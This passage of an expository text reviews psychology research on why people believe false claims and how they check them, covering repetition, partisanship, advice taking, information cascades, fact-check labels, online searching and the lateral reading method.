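Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) taught participants the supposed meanings of words in Hopi, a Native American language, with statements such as "A monishna is a star". The word "true" or "false" appeared after each statement. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and participants had to press a button. These interruptions led them to remember more false statements as true, but not more true statements as false. In a later study, people read crime reports in which red print marked the false details. Distracted readers recommended prison terms nearly twice as long when the false details made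 the crime seem worse as when they made it seem milder.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) later found that interruptions did not make people more likely to remember a false statement as true if knowing it was false was informative. For example, someone who learns that a man does not own a television knows something about him. People learned almost nothing from finding out that Gilbert's statements were false, because someone who learns that a monishna is not a star still has no idea what it is.

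Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used statements that participants already knew something about, such as the claim that soft soap is edible. Distracted participants had no trouble rejecting these, but they did show Gilbert's pattern when they knew little about the subject. People can therefore reject a false claim at once if they know enough about the subject. Laypeople lack that knowledge when they depend on experts, so Gilbert's account may still apply to a claim about drug chemistry.

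Labels do not always help, even when readers have time to think. Pantazi and colleagues (2018) found that details clearly marked as false affected people's judgements of a crime even when nothing distracted them. For ordinary news, however, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

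In *Thinking Hard, Thinking Smart*, however, Lee and Chung (2026) found that 988 participants judged news articles true more often than false when they saw no fact-check. The proportion of false items, how plausible they are and the wording of the question could all affect how often people judge items true, so neither result supports a universal tendency to believe or to doubt.

### Hearing it again

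Repetition makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the new statements barely changed. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation.

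The usual explanation is that people process a familiar sentence more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth. The habit is sensible if most of what people hear is true, because true statements probably come up more often than any particular falsehood. It misleads them when someone repeats a false claim on purpose, or when a feed shows the same false post many times.

Knowing the facts does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed people false statements, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Reading a statement once made it seem truer the next time, even to people who knew that the skirt is called a kilt. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found the same effect after a single exposure to false news headlines from Facebook, but not with absurd statements such as "The earth is a perfect square".

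Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) weakened the effect by asking some participants to judge whether statements were true when they first read them. If these participants knew the facts, repetition did not make the false statements seem truer later. They had apparently used their knowledge at the first reading, which other readers did not think to do.

The team that tested the cash bonuses also tested whether familiarity reduces checking. In early 2025 it invited participants back, and 111 of them judged nine items they had seen in 2023 and nine new ones. Checking of the old items fell by about 15 percentage points relative to the new ones. The researchers take this as evidence that familiarity makes people less attentive. But they had given everyone the correct answers at the end of the 2023 session, so some participants may have checked less because they remembered the answers.

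### Inattention or party loyalty

Psychologists disagree about whether people fall for false political news because they do not think or because they think in order to defend their side. *The psychology of fake news* distinguishes discernment, which is how well a person tells true news from false, from overall belief, which is how much news a person believes, whether true or false. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these two measures.

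The law professor Dan Kahan is the best-known defender of motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion that suits their group. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the results came from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
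|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved for 75% of those who used the cream and 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm. Many people instead see that the rash improved for 223 cream users and conclude that the cream works. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers got the right answer more often.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Partisans read this table correctly more often when the right answer suited their politics. The gap was 45 percentage points among those who were good with numbers and 25 among those who were not. If partisan mistakes came from a lack of thought, those who were good with numbers should have had the smaller gap. Kahan concludes that people use their skill with numbers to defend their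 side.

In *Lazy, Not Biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) gave 3,446 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The participants also rated the accuracy of true and false political headlines. If Kahan is right, people who did well on the reflection test should have been better at talking themselves into false headlines that flattered their side. Instead, they believed such headlines less than other people did and were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

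Differences in the materials probably explain some of the disagreement. A table about gun control takes effort to read, and someone who dislikes what it seems to show has a reason to keep looking for a different result. A made-up headline is usually implausible, so a moment's thought helps readers judge it, whatever their politics. Neither team assigned people to be numerate or reflective, so education or political knowledge could explain part of either pattern.

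Kahan's result could also be explained without loyalty. A voter who has good evidence that gun bans work would be right to check a table more carefully if it seems to contradict that evidence. The mayor's critic and supporter likewise drew different conclusions from the same report without making a mistake. To tell whether loyalty or earlier evidence explains the result, researchers would need to know what participants believed beforehand and how strong their evidence for it was.

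In the pooled evidence, Pfänder and Altay found no sign that people were better or worse at telling true news from false when the news suited their politics, but people were more sceptical of news that did not. Party loyalty therefore seems to affect how much people believe more than how well they tell true from false.

Political fit has a smaller and less consistent effect on checking than on belief. In one of Jun's experiments, Democrats and Republicans were each more likely to call their own side's statements true, but the presence of other people still reduced their flagging. In the experiment on bonuses, Democrats were about 9 points more likely to check items that favoured Republicans. Republicans showed no such pattern, but only about 60 of the people with the button were Republicans, too few to show much. *Trust, Then Verify* (Walter, Edgerly and Saucier, 2021) found no effect of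 political fit on willingness to check an article about gun policy. People were more inclined to check the article if they thought it was accurate, perhaps to confirm what they already believed.

### Thinking about sharing

Inattention also explains a gap between what people believe and what they pass on. Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues showed 1,015 Americans 36 true and false headlines, asking some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but said they would share them only 6 points more often. Whether a headline fit their politics mattered about twice as much for sharing as for judging accuracy. People could apparently tell which headlines were true but made little use of this when deciding what to share.

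MIT Sloan describes a similar gap in a study across several countries. At the end, 79% of participants said it was very or extremely important to share only accurate news, but 77% of those people had shared at least one false statement during the study. Some of them may have believed the false statements or overstated how much they cared about accuracy.

Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*, tested whether considering what to share affects what people believe. They showed 3,157 Americans headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants judged only how accurate each headline was, while others also said whether they would share it. Participants who answered both questions were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those who judged only accuracy. According to MIT News, those asked about sharing first were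 35% worse.

Participants in this experiment had no real audience, so just thinking about sharing was enough to produce the effect. The question about sharing may have drawn their attention to whether a headline was funny or would please friends. They may also have called a headline accurate to justify having said they would share it. This second explanation is closer to motivated reasoning, although the motive is to look consistent rather than partisan loyalty.

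The evidence that reminders correct inattention is weaker than the early results suggested. Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online* reports an independent attempt to repeat a 2020 experiment in which a reminder about accuracy had more than doubled sharing discernment. The new team found no effect at first, then one about half the original size after adding many more participants. The large effect that Pennycook and Rand calculated across twenty experiments came from their own group's studies, so the independent result deserves some weight. Both results support the idea that inattention plays a part, but they differ on how large it is.

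Wendy Wood and her colleagues blame habit instead. They argue that people who share often have learned from likes and comments to share whatever gets a reaction, without thinking much about accuracy or politics. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) note that most users say they care about accuracy and are not trying to mislead anyone. But Transparent Replications, a project that re-examines psychology papers, found serious faults in one study behind the habit account, including numbers it could not reproduce from the original data. It judged the evidence inadequate, though it said the claim could still be true.

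### Strangers' headlines and old friends

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a few minutes and used claims from strangers. In several, half of the claims were false, and participants usually knew that some were. Checking was therefore more worthwhile than it is in ordinary life. The commuter would be foolish to check posts in her mostly reliable online group as often as headlines in an experiment. People who check 40% of items in such a task may check far fewer at home, perhaps with good reason.

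A short task also leaves out what people have learned about a source over time. The patient may have known her friend for twenty years and seen which of the friend's warnings turned out to be true. Goldman thought this kind of record was the most useful evidence for a novice. A researcher can randomly assign a username, a number of likes or a one-dollar bonus, but not twenty years of friendship or of listening to the same broadcaster. When people don't check what such a source tells them, we cannot tell from these experiments whether they have become less vigilant, as readers in company did, or are relying on a good record.

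Long trust might also weaken remedies such as reminders and vigilance exercises. If Nguyen is right about trust, these could help people check a stranger's headline but do nothing when the headline comes from a favourite presenter.

The bonus experiment gives a small hint that relationships matter. People were more likely to check an item if they meant to discuss it with family or friends, but not if they meant to repost it on social media. The researchers suggest that people want to protect those close to them and their own reputation with them. But the finding relies on what participants said they would do, and items worth discussing may differ from other items in ways the ratings did not measure. To study lasting trust more directly, researchers could ask people to check posts from accounts they have followed for years and similar posts from strangers. They would also need to know how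 accurate those accounts had been, because checking a reliable account less often than a stranger's is not a mistake.

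## Experiments on whose word people accept

Relying on a familiar source without checking it is safe only if the reader chose that source well. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people generally have the means to choose well. Speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners had no protection against this, listening would often do them more harm than good, and they would have little reason to keep listening. Since people constantly rely on each other's word, Sperber and colleagues conclude that people must have mental abilities, which they call epistemic vigilance, for filtering what others tell them.

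Some of this vigilance concerns the content of a message, such as whether it fits what the listener already knows. The rest concerns whether the source is competent and benevolent, meaning that the speaker has real information and intends to share it. Both can change with the topic and the situation. A friend may give good advice about Japanese prints except when she has one to sell. Keeping track of this takes effort, so people often settle for a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, some participants saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and rated how trustworthy they looked. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had no time limit.

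The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that listeners are too poor at spotting lies for their vigilance to explain why communication works, and that speakers' honesty explains it better. Sperber (2013) replies, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, that speakers are honest largely because of that vigilance. They may both be partly right, since a listener who misses a lie may still discover it later, which gives a speaker who has to deal with the same people again a reason to be careful. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, expects people to make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

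### Children choosing between informants

If people can judge whose word to accept, they may show this ability early. Sobel and Finiasz, in *How Children Learn From Others*, describe the usual test. A child watches two strangers name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. One stranger then calls an object the child has never seen a "dax", the other calls it a "wug", and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. Names are arbitrary, so the child can only go by the speakers' records. In an early version of the test, three- and four-year-olds chose the accurate speaker's word more often.

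Sobel and Finiasz reviewed 63 papers, with 6,525 participants, on whether children prefer to learn from accurate speakers, and found that even the youngest groups did. But the evidence on two-year-olds is mixed. In one experiment, they learned new words equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant speakers. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal and his colleagues think young children start with a strong bias towards believing what people tell them and learn to be selective later.

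*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds already prefer the word of a benevolent speaker, but that children only understand at about four that what a liar says is false. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019) pooled 88 experiments with three- to six-year-olds. In some of them, children had to choose between a knowledgeable speaker with bad social traits and a less knowledgeable one with good traits. Three-year-olds showed no preference for the knowledgeable speaker, but older children consistently chose that speaker.

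Preschoolers tend to believe a confident speaker when they have no better evidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, they sided with the more confident of two speakers in 59% of trials, but in only about 40% when they had first heard that speaker make mistakes about familiar animals.

The speakers in these tests are easy to tell apart, since an adult who gets the name of a common animal wrong is plainly a bad source. The experiments therefore support the claim that children can judge a speaker by their record, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone can recognise a skilled imitator of the kind Porter describes.

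### Whether people believe by default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine holds that people believe what others say, without considering that it might be false, unless something triggers suspicion. He began to develop this view after his first lie-detection experiment, in which he and a colleague made some participants suspicious, and even those participants tended to judge statements honest.

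Levine sees this default as useful because most people are honest most of the time. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he writes that people in the default state correctly believe honest messages and fall for lies. Someone who believes everything is therefore right nine times in ten if nine in ten statements are honest, and right half the time in an experiment where half are lies.

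Sperber and colleagues argue that people could not notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already somewhat vigilant. They compare listeners to pedestrians in a crowd, who walk without fear of collision but still pay some attention to everyone else and become more careful when somebody behaves oddly. On this view, a person can monitor a speaker without feeling any doubt.

Both sides think that people believe most of what they hear, and that watching a speaker's face and manner is a poor way to catch a lie. Sperber and colleagues note that even trained adults do badly at this, including when the liars are three years old. An observer who sees a person believe a true statement cannot tell whether that person was monitoring the speaker. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares Levine's theory with another rival, which holds that people weigh whatever evidence they have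 by how informative it seems, and reach a verdict of "true" in the same way as a verdict of "lie". Both theories predict more doubt after a warning that many statements are false, because the warning is a trigger on Levine's theory and a piece of evidence on the other.

Gilbert's version of default belief, on which the mind first accepts every statement and marks only the false ones, is easier to test. If he is right, people should remember that a statement was labelled false better than that one was labelled true. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 German speakers 60 claims about invented products, most with a badge marking them as true or false. For half the participants most badges said "true", and for the other half most said "false". Using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, the researchers found that participants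 remembered "true" badges about as well as "false" ones, whichever kind was more common. But in *Processing of veracity cues*, whose participants read connected accounts of events, people more often mistook false details for true ones, as Gilbert would expect.

Neither experiment tests Levine's theory directly, because putting a badge on an advertisement already raises the question of whether the advertisement is true. His theory is mostly about situations where nobody has raised that question, and these are hard to study because asking people whether they believe something raises it.

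### Using too little advice

If people believed whatever others told them, they would take advice readily. The experiments on advice find the opposite. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a woman guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an adviser says 600 km, and she settles on 460 km. She has moved 60 of the 200 km towards the adviser's figure, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.3. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, that is the typical average in such experiments. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way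 towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. They responded to signs of competence, as the theory of vigilance predicts, but on average they gave even the most promising advisers less weight than their own estimates.

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) describes a task in which people estimate a true value from several imperfect measurements. Researchers can give the adviser exactly as many measurements as the participant, so that the best weight to give the advice is one half. Participants in both Germany and China gave it too little weight, although the Chinese participants used more of it, mainly because they more often averaged the two estimates.

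People who give advice too little weight lose most when the adviser is much better than they are, as a doctor or a regulator usually is. Suppose the woman and her adviser make unrelated errors of the same typical size, and call the average squared error of either estimate 1. If she gives the advice a weight w, her average squared error is (1 − w)² + w². This is 1 if she ignores the advice, 0.5 if she averages the two estimates and 0.58 if her weight is 0.3, so even a weight of 0.3 gives her most of the possible benefit. Now suppose the adviser's typical error is half of hers. The best weight is then 0.8, which reduces her squared error to 0.2. If she moves only 48% of the way, as people did with advisers who sounded good, it is about 0.33, which is more than 50% higher.

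An average weight of 0.3 can also come from people who use advice in different ways. If seven people in ten ignored an equally good adviser and three adopted the advice outright, their average weight would be 0.3, but they could expect no gain in accuracy because each would be relying on a single estimate.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 participants to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and say how confident they were. Participants then saw the judgement and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. The researchers compared participants' answers with the best possible answer on each trial, which a Bayesian model calculated from the information the participant had. Participants relied more on better advisers but still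 gave their own judgement too much weight, even in a second experiment where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible answers when they had the best advisers.

The results support Worsnip's worry that people who weigh an expert's word against their own reasons will give their own reasons too much weight. But participants in these experiments always had their own estimate, unlike a patient taking an expert's word on how a tablet dissolves. Schultze and Chen mention research in which people used advice more when the task was hard, so the bias may be weakest where laypeople depend on experts most.

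### Sticking to one's own hint

Copying is another way of relying on other people's judgement, and the cascade model makes exact predictions about it. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had participants guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant drew one ball in private and heard the earlier guesses, but did not see the earlier balls. Each urn had a different majority colour, which made up two-thirds of its balls, so a ball was as reliable as the hints in the earlier example. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the earlier guesses made it rational to copy.

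Pooled results are less favourable to the model. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments to calculate, from participants' actual behaviour, which choice paid best in each situation. When it paid to follow others against their own information, participants earned only 53% of what they could have, hardly more than by choosing at random. On average, they abandoned their own hint only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, whereas a rational participant would do so as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1.

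In the earlier example, the odds that the third person's hint was wrong were only 5 to 4, so Weizsäcker's average participant would follow her own hint and the cascade would not start with her.

This stubbornness costs the individual money but can help everyone who comes later, because a person who follows her own hint reveals it. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used longer sequences and found that cascades kept collapsing and forming again. When a cascade reversed, it changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Laboratory cascades are therefore less stable than the simplest model predicts, and perhaps less harmful. But the participants knew that they had a useful hint of their own. The many Facebook users who shared the old inhaler recall probably had none, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they would have resisted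 copying.

### Party as a guide to competence

People who give too little weight to strangers' opinions may still give a lot to the opinions of their own side. *Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement affects trust on a subject unrelated to politics. Participants sorted geometric shapes into categories and earned money for correct answers. They could first learn the political opinions of several partners, which were in fact computer programs, and how often each partner sorted the shapes correctly. They then chose whom to consult.

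Participants wrongly concluded that politically like-minded partners were better at sorting shapes, and consulted them too often, even when the evidence showed that those partners were less skilled. They were also more influenced by these partners' answers. The result held in two samples. These adults did worse than the four-year-olds in the children's experiments, who put knowledge before social traits, although the children's informants were much easier to tell apart.

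Party also affects opinions about policy. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave American students a description of either a generous welfare programme or a harsh one. Students who did not learn where the parties stood judged the programme by its content, so liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. Students who learned which party backed it followed their own party, so liberals supported even the harsh programme if they thought that Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the generous one if they thought that Republicans did. The students denied that their party had influenced them but thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

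Cohen's students read only the description and the party's position. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether knowing a leader's position makes people less receptive to arguments against it. They gave 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, 48 messages in all, and in some conditions told them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people knew the leader's position.

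People therefore seem to add the leader's word and the arguments together. If loyalty stopped people from thinking, the arguments would no longer have persuaded them once the leader had spoken. The experiment covered far more issues than Cohen's, so it is the better guide to politics in general. The two results are compatible, because a leader's word can outweigh an argument that people still take into account.

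### Logos, crowds and experts

Readers can take cues from a story's publisher as well as from party, so platforms could show which outlet published a story in the hope that readers will discount unreliable ones. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Effectively Reduce Susceptibility to Misinformation on Social Media*, tested this with nearly 7,000 Americans and found that making the publisher more visible changed belief in headlines very little. The name mattered only when it conflicted with the headline, for instance when a plausible headline came from an outlet that people distrusted. Headlines from such outlets usually sounded implausible anyway, so the name added little.

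A logo might be more useful when someone attacks a true story. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 47 posts based on real ones from the UK, Italy and Germany. About 6,600 people each saw nine posts and said how accurate they were and whether they would like or share them, which produced more than 170,000 observations. Some posts came with user comments calling them false, which was correct for the false posts but wrong for the true ones. The researchers call the wrong comments "miscorrections".

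Correct comments made false posts seem less accurate, but miscorrections also made true posts seem less accurate in all three countries. Extra likes, extra comments or a link to a supporting website did not significantly strengthen the effect of either kind of comment. In Germany, some true posts carried the logo of a news organisation, usually a well-known one such as the public broadcaster's *Tagesschau*, and miscorrections lowered belief in these too. This suggests that a logo gives little protection against a stranger's comment such as "Fearmongering". The researchers did not show the logos without hostile comments, so it is unclear whether a logo raises belief by itself.

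Stöckel and colleagues think readers treat such comments as a quick warning and do not reason much about them, because a link should have made a difference if readers had weighed the evidence. But participants could not open the links, and a reader who has no idea whether a story is true may reasonably take a stranger's doubt as weak evidence against it.

Corrections from other users can have very small effects. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested short comments under false COVID-19 posts with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK. The comments lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and most of these reductions were not statistically significant. Including a link to a news organisation's fact-check increased the reduction by 0.05 points on average, which was also not significant. British participants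 hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so there was little to correct.

Altay and colleagues also cite evidence that the content of a correction matters more than its author. In one experiment, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. This matters for platforms such as X, where ordinary users write fact-checks called Community Notes. A note appears on a post once a diverse group of users has rated it helpful. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, compared such notes with fact-checks from the news agency Reuters. They showed 102 X users six invented posts about homelessness, four of them false, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be true, both before and after they saw the fact-check.

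| Average rating of how likely a post was to be true | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False posts, Reuters fact-check | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| False posts, Community Note | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| True posts, Reuters fact-check | 75.2% | 77.4% |
| True posts, Community Note | 73.1% | 80.5% |

The researchers had expected Reuters to do better, but the two kinds of fact-check did not differ significantly in effect. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points, so it does not show that crowds and experts are equally persuasive. It also had no group that rated the posts twice without seeing a fact-check, so some of the change may have come from the second rating. More strikingly, neither source had much effect, since people still gave the false posts nearly even odds of being true after reading why they were wrong.

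### Bias or reasonable inference

Trust in one's own party could be a bias or a sensible conclusion from past agreement, as in Rini's argument and the example of the mayor. Stöckel and colleagues note that motivated reasoning and Bayesian updating often predict the same behaviour, so an experiment has to be designed to tell them apart.

Cohen's experiment cannot show how much weight students should have given their party's position, because there is no agreed answer to whether a welfare programme is good. A student who knows little about welfare, but thinks her party shares her aims and has studied the matter, learns something from its endorsement, and Downs would have advised her to use it. She should probably still give some weight to what the programme pays, and Cohen's students seem to have given it hardly any once they knew the party's position. The experiment by Tappin and his colleagues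 has the same limit. It counts against the idea that loyalty stops people from taking in arguments, but it cannot show whether they gave their leader too much weight.

The shape-sorting experiment comes closer, because the answers were right or wrong and participants could see each partner's record. A participant who thinks her own politics come from good judgement might reasonably start with some trust in people who agree with her, taking their agreement as a sign that they have good judgement too. But a little contrary evidence should be enough to change her mind.

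Suppose each partner is either skilled and sorts 80% of shapes correctly, or guesses and gets 50% right. The participant initially thinks a like-minded partner has a 70% chance of being skilled, and an opponent only 30%. She then sees ten answers from each, of which the like-minded partner gets five right and the opponent eight. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the like-minded partner is skilled falls to 20%, and the opponent's rises to 75%. Even a participant with a strong initial preference should now consult the opponent. People who keep consulting the like-minded partner after seeing such records are not making a reasonable inference from past agreement.

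Participants may not be acting out of loyalty either. People can more easily remember who agreed with them about politics than how often each of several partners was right, so they may have relied on that. Researchers could rule this out by keeping each partner's score on the screen. If participants still preferred the like-minded partner when the political opponent had the better score, and money depended on the answer, poor memory could not be the reason.

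The moving-dots task would also suit this purpose if the advisers had political labels. Participants would see the records of two advisers with identical records and opposite politics, and researchers would then compare how much weight participants gave each one's advice. Any difference would be due to the label. Giving an adviser less weight than the ideal would not be a sign of partisanship, since people underuse even neutral advisers.

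## Experiments on what happens when people do check

The commuter who phoned the highways department caught nine in ten false reports and never doubted a true one, but few real checks are that good. People who check a claim online usually use a search engine, look into the source or, lately, ask a chatbot. Any of these can leave them worse informed, depending on what they find.

### Searching for a story

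Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites on the left and the right. In all but one experiment, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication, when fact-checking sites had rarely covered them. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers, usually five, rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the truth.

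In two experiments, the researchers asked a random group to search online before rating articles and compared them with a group who were not asked to search. In the other three, the same people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table shows the change in the percentage of ratings that were "true".

| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
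| New articles, same people twice | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| The same articles months later, same people twice | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| New COVID-19 articles, same people twice | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| New articles, separate groups, Google searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

The increases for false articles were all statistically significant, but the 2.1 and 3.0 for true articles could be due to chance. Without searching, people rated false articles true roughly a third of the time, so searching raised that share by about a fifth in the first four experiments. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to "false or misleading".

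Searching mostly made people more likely to believe the stories they looked up, whether true or false. Whether that leaves someone better informed depends on what share of those stories are false. If believing a false story is as bad as disbelieving a true one, the two experiments with separate groups imply that searching helps as long as fewer than about 57% of the stories are false. In the other three experiments, the limit is between 23% and 42%. A person who looks up everything she reads in a decent newspaper would therefore probably become slightly better informed, but someone who looks up only suspicious stories might not.

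The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. For four of the experiments, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the false articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their vote. The results pointed in the same direction, but in two of the four the main effect was no longer significant.

### What the search returned

The fifth experiment shows why searching might mislead. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and the researchers scored the sites with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news outlets for reliability. At least one unreliable site appeared in the results of 38% of people who searched about a false article, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. People were more likely than the control group to believe the false article if at least 10% of the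 sites in their results were unreliable, but not if they saw only very reliable sites.

The researchers did not assign the search results at random, so people who got bad results may have differed from the others in ways that also made them easier to mislead. But the pattern fits the idea of a data void, a topic on which a search engine has little credible material to return. A false story often covers something no mainstream outlet has reported, and low-quality sites copy each other, so the searcher finds several pages that seem to confirm the story.

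The quality of the results depended heavily on the words people typed. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's own headline or web address. When people searched this way about false articles, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten, compared with 21% of the other searches. Part of that gap arose because the search found the article itself, but after the researchers removed the original article the figures were still 57% and 18%.

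One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that used "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led to the people who had invented or copied it. Alex Jones told his listeners what to search for, but a misleading headline can steer a search without instructions. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by pasting in the headline. People who agreed with the article's politics were slightly more likely to see unreliable results, but that difference could be chance.

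Searching does not always mislead people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They doubted the videos before they searched, and people who doubt a claim may search for different things than people who half believe it.

Both results also depend on what search engines returned at the time. A 2024 Columbia Journalism Review article, co-written by one of the search researchers, noted that AI-written summaries were replacing the traditional list of links, with unknown effects. People who read a summary don't have to choose a link, but the summary can still draw on the sites that fill a data void.

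### Checking a claim about one's own group

People also search differently when a claim relates to their identity. For *Iranian scientists and French showers*, Gottlieb, Baker and Détienne (2023) recruited eight pairs of adults from England and France and showed them six real tweets that were neither obviously true nor obviously false. Each pair chose two tweets to check together on Google while the researchers recorded their conversation.

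Jonathan, an English professor, and Pierre, a French one, doubted a tweet claiming that most science and engineering graduates in Iran are women, and looked into it. Google's first result cited *Forbes*. Jonathan confirmed that the page really belonged to *Forbes* and found the same claim on other sites. By the end of their 21-remark exchange, both men were fully convinced.

Anath, who is French, and Hannah, who is English, made 147 remarks while checking a tweet about how few French people shower every day. Anath wanted to know whether there was a proper study, followed the link to the polling company, and asked who the company was and how many people it had questioned. Hannah said she would have stopped once she saw that the claim came from a survey. The pair found the study sound but changed their ratings much less than the two men had.

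Two English women, Annette and Francine, checked the same tweet. Both had already rated it totally credible, and neither changed her rating after a search they spent mostly joking about the French.

Claims about the participants' own group or a rival group therefore seem to have prompted longer checks in one pair and a search for confirmation in another. The researchers call this change of standard "epistemic switching". Anath's higher standard was not necessarily a bias, because she knew more about French life than Hannah did and a surprising claim deserves a closer look. A lower standard for an equally surprising claim that flattered the French would indicate bias, but the researchers did not test for that. The study had only 16 participants, so it can suggest how identity affects checking but cannot show how often it does.

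Identity may also affect whom people ask. In *Identity-Driven News Authentication Strategy in Echo Chambers*, Chen and Tao (2026) report a national survey of 1,453 people in Taiwan. They found that people in echo chambers were more inclined than others to check news with people they know and with fact-checks. Someone who checks with friends from the same echo chamber will tend to hear the same thing again, so checking more in this way need not make their beliefs more accurate.

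### Lateral reading

The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, and its official-looking logo or domain name often misled them. The fact-checkers left almost at once to see what others said about the site, and they reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading, because the reader moves sideways across browser tabs instead of down the page.

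Suppose the patient with the blood pressure tablets lands on an unfamiliar site which says that the recall is a cover-up. To read laterally, she would do the following:

1. Stop before reading the article closely, since she cannot judge its chemistry and its design tells her little.
2. Open a new tab and search for the name of the site or the organisation behind it, not for the headline.
3. See what others say about it, for example on Wikipedia or in established news outlets, and who pays for it.
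4. Look for the original source of the claim, or for better coverage of it.
5. Return to the article only if the site seems worth her time.

The second step makes this approach different from the searches that went wrong. A search for "engineered famine" returns pages by people who use the phrase, while a search for the site's name may return pages by people who have examined the site.

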